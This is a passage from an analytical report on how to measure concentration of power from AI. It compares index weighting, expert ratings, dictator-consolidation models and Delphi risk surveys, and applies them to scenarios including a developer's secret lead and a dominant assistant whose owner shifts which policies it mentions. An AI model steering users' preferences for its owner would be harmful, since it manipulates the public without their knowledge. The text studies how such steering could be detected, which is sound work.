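| Highest single score | 9 | 5 | A |
| Mean with half the weight on bases | 6 | 5 | A |
| Mean with half the weight on means | 4 | 5 | B |

Each rule implies a theory of how power works. The geometric mean falls sharply when any one score is very low, which makes sense if an actor needs strength on all three dimensions to get results. Using the highest score makes sense if strength on one dimension is enough. For example, a company with AI that could disable a country's power grid would be dangerous even if it had no allies in the legislature. The arithmetic mean implies that an extra point on one dimension always makes up for a lost point on another, but Baldwin thinks politics has no such exchange rate.

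Under any weighted arithmetic mean of these scores, A ranks above B if bases get more weight than means, and below B if they get less. If analysts drew the weights at random to test the ranking, each company would rank first half the time. The scores alone therefore cannot settle which company is more powerful. A Delphi panel could agree on weights, but the ranking would then partly reflect what the panel considered important. Panellists from the technology sector would also have an interest in the result.

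Indices often put different resources on a common scale by giving the largest holder of each the top score and everyone else a proportion of it. If the largest holder of chips doubles its stock, every other holder's score halves, even though none of them has lost any chips. That may be right for a contest in which only relative strength matters, but it would be wrong for judging whether a university has enough computing capacity for its research.

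### Experts who rate the present

Researchers cannot use statistics to answer some of the most important questions about AI and power, such as whether a government could realistically replace its main AI supplier. V-Dem has the same problem in measuring democracy and relies on expert ratings. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns these ratings into scores. About five experts independently rate each country for each year. On political killings, for example, they choose from five categories, from systematic killing to none.

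The categories have written definitions, but experts still apply them differently. As Pemstein and colleagues put it, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'". Their model assumes that each expert perceives the true situation with some error:

perceived level = true level + error

The expert then picks a category by comparing the level they perceive with their own thresholds. Suppose two countries both have a true level of 1.0. Strict experts answer "mostly respected", which scores 3, only when the level is above 1.2, while generous ones do so above 0.8. If all the experts perceive the level correctly, strict ones give both countries a 2 and generous ones give both a 3. If four of the first country's five experts are strict and four of the second country's five are generous, the averages are 2.2 and 2.8, and the difference comes entirely from who did the rating.

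The model estimates each expert's thresholds together with the true levels, so it can give the two countries similar scores. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings contain more random error, and reports how uncertain each estimate is. Comparing thresholds across countries requires some experts who have rated more than one country, but most V-Dem experts rate only one, which makes the adjustment harder.

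An AI version could ask experts in each country how quickly its tax office could change supplier, or how many people would have to cooperate for an illegal order to succeed. V-Dem's experience suggests caution with repeated ratings, because experts often assign one rating to a whole stable period, so their errors repeat from year to year. Ten years of identical ratings may be one judgement, and an analyst who treated them as ten would be too confident that nothing had changed.

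The other precaution is to preserve sudden changes in the scores. Pemstein and colleagues tried versions of the model that linked each year's score to the previous year's, but these smoothed over abrupt breaks. In Germany, good scores after the war pulled up the estimates for the years of the Holocaust, although every expert had put those years in the worst category. A similar model could make a rapid seizure of power with AI look gradual.

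No statistical model can correct an error that all the experts share. If none of them knows that a company is keeping a far more powerful AI model private, their ratings may agree closely and still be wrong.

### Inferring a ruler's power from events

*Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies* (Sumner and Gandhi, 2020) estimates how far a dictator has escaped the control of other members of the regime, which is closer to concentration itself. Dictators usually come to power with the support of elites who can also remove them. Those who get through this early period are more likely to stay in office. The estimate uses observable signs such as purges, cabinet changes and the number of offices the dictator holds.

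A simplified calculation shows how such signs serve as evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a ruler has consolidated power. If purges occur in 40% of years under rulers who have consolidated power and in 10% of years under those who have not, a purge raises the probability to 80%. Further signs raise or lower it. The actual model places rulers on a continuous scale and estimates from the data how informative each sign is.

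This approach could help show whether power inside an AI company belongs to the organisation or to one person, which an HHI for companies cannot do. Signs of personal control might include a chief executive who replaces independent directors, also becomes chair of the board, or gains sole authority to instruct the company's internal models.

The same indicator may mean different things in different organisations, however. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, criticises earlier models, including Sumner and Gandhi's, for assuming that each indicator has the same effect in every regime, and uses a model that lets the effects vary. For example, a ruling party may restrain a dictator in a country with a working legislature but do little in one dominated by its army.

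Kaire also argues that elites need two things to check a dictator: a share of power, such as positions in the party or the army, and enough cohesion to act together. The formula combines them as follows:

capacity to act together = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

An elite with illustrative scores of 0.8 for power-sharing and 0.5 for cohesion has a capacity of 1.2. A perfectly cohesive elite with almost no share of power, which Kaire thinks roughly describes North Korea, might score 0.1 for power-sharing and 1 for cohesion, giving a capacity of 0.2. Adding the two scores would make these elites look similar, at 1.3 and 1.1. Here a theory determines how to combine the dimensions, so critics can dispute the theory rather than arbitrary weights.

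Kaire's theory also implies that spreading power among more people can leave a ruler less constrained. Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, recalled that his power grew when the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard was no longer indispensable. Something similar could happen in a company if an investor with 30% of the votes sold their shares to thousands of small shareholders. The HHI for votes would fall, but the founder would no longer face anyone able to organise an opposition.

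Applying these models to AI companies would be difficult because there are so few companies. Kaire used data on 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017. With perhaps ten frontier developers and a few years of records, researchers could not estimate how informative each sign is from these data alone. They would have to borrow estimates from dictatorships or ordinary companies, which may not resemble AI developers closely enough.

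### Experts who predict harm

The 272 experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave power centralisation an average expected severity of 3.47 out of 5 over the five years to 2030. This placed it fourth among 24 risks, within 0.02 points of the top. On average, they estimated an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and an 11% chance if they took practical and affordable measures. When asked to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, a higher share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

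The 18% averages the experts' beliefs about future harm and does not measure how concentrated power is. According to the study, its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". V-Dem's scores are also built from opinions, but its experts rate conditions in a particular year, and other researchers can compare the ratings with court records or reports of killings. The Delphi forecasts are about what happens by 2030, so nobody can check them against outcomes yet.

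The experts were also judging something broader than a takeover. The study's definition of power centralisation includes unequal benefits and rising inequality, so someone who expected AI to widen income gaps could give power centralisation a high score without expecting anyone to seize control. Catastrophic harm could mean losses of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The study acknowledges that these thresholds may not be equally serious.

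An average can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 70% and the rest put it at 5%, the average is 18%, the same as if everybody had answered 18%. The study found that experts disagreed most about the extremes, and disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as this one. The panel may also have been unusually worried, because people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and panel members rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise.

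If a second survey in 2027 put the figure at 25%, the change could mean that power had become more concentrated, that different people had taken part, or that the same people had changed their minds after reading about a cyberattack. The survey is useful for deciding which risks to measure, but it cannot replace measuring them.

### Four developments through every measure

The choice between an index and a profile matters most when the measures disagree. The table shows how each measure would respond to four developments. In the first, a company releases a strong open-weight model that almost everyone runs on chips belonging to the same few owners. In the second, a developer secretly gains a large lead. In the third, AI reduces the need for people's work, but everyone keeps the vote and government payments replace lost wages. In the fourth, the company behind a dominant assistant changes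 which policies the assistant tends to mention.

| Measure | Open-weight model, same chips | Secret lead | Less need for labour, same votes | Dominant assistant changes emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Model market spreads out; chip ownership does not | Public figures may show less concentration (misleading) | Income inequality may not change (misleading) | Market share already high; no change |
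| Who gets their way | Little change at first | No change until the company uses its lead | No change while the government still does what voters want (misleading) | Public appears to get its way (misleading) |
| Agenda control | Many providers, but the same omissions (misleading if counted as independent) | No change | Little change at first | Changes |
| Preference shaping | Developer can no longer steer the copies | No change until the company uses its lead | No change | Changes if the new emphasis serves the owner |
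| Dependence | Falls on developers, not on chip owners | Changes only with data from inside the company | Changes first | No change |
| What people can achieve | Increases | Almost no change | No change (misleading) | No change (misleading) |
| Expert ratings | Depend on whether the question is about models or chips | No change, with false agreement | No change if the question is only about elections (misleading) | Depend on whether anyone notices |

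#### Open models on concentrated chips

Suppose that half the customers of each of the five companies with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of AI use switch to the open-weight model, and that fifty small providers each end up with 1% of the market. The HHI for AI services falls from 2,850 to about 760, but the HHI for the ownership of compute does not change if all fifty rent their chips from the same cloud companies as before.

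Both figures are accurate. Customers can leave a provider that raises its prices, and many people can do things they could not afford before. But the owners of the chips could raise costs for every provider at once. An agenda audit would also be wrong if it treated the fifty providers as independent, because copies of one model tend to leave out the same options unless the providers retrain them.

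#### A secret lead

A company's secret lead in AI is the hardest case for every method to measure. Published market shares may even move in the wrong direction, and Heitzig and Potham's total hardly changes unless other people lose options. Records of lobbying and public opinion contain nothing unusual until the company acts.

Combining these six measures would make the problem worse, because none of them can detect the company's lead and their agreement could be mistaken for strong evidence that nothing has changed. Agreement would be convincing only if the measures included one that could detect the lead, such as an outside evaluator's tests of the company's internal models.

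#### Votes without leverage

Voting power stays the same after automation, and household income and people's ability to reach their goals may also stay the same. Only measures of dependence change early, and even among these, labour's share of income may lag. The other measures would change if the government later cut the payments and ignored the protests. By then, the people who wanted to reverse the cut would have less to bargain with.

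#### A dominant assistant changes its emphasis

Suppose one assistant has 80% of users, so the HHI is at least 6,400. This figure reflects the owner's opportunity to influence people but does not change when the owner acts on it. Auditors ask the assistant 500 times how a town could lower its electricity bills, and 40% of the answers mention a publicly owned supplier. When they repeat the test a year later, only 10% do, a fall of 30 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5 points.

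Even without an independent rival to compare the assistant with, auditors who kept its earlier answers can compare them with its current ones. If the answers have changed, the auditors would still need to find out why. Public suppliers might have become more expensive, or the new version might have been trained on different documents. If costs had not changed and the company had just bought a private electricity supplier, the case for preference shaping or agenda control would be much stronger.

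If residents came to prefer a private supplier and the council chose one, the measures that ignore the assistant would be reassuring, because policy would match public opinion. Persuasion cannot improve the goal-based score, but it also cannot be detected from that score.

#### What an average would show

An index could average the first six measures in the table, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for greater concentration. If the open-weight release lowers the resource score by 20 points, and the score for what people can achieve by 10 because more people can do more, the index falls by 5 points. If automation raises the dependence score by 30 points, the index rises by 5. If both happen in the same year, the index does not change, although people have gained access to AI and lost leverage over their government.

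A profile would show both changes, but its readers would still have to decide when to worry. One option is to raise an alarm whenever any measure crosses a threshold. If each of the six measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 26%. Requiring two measures to cross their thresholds cuts this to about 3%, but that rule would miss the loss of leverage, because only dependence changes early on. Neither rule would detect the secret lead without data from inside the company.
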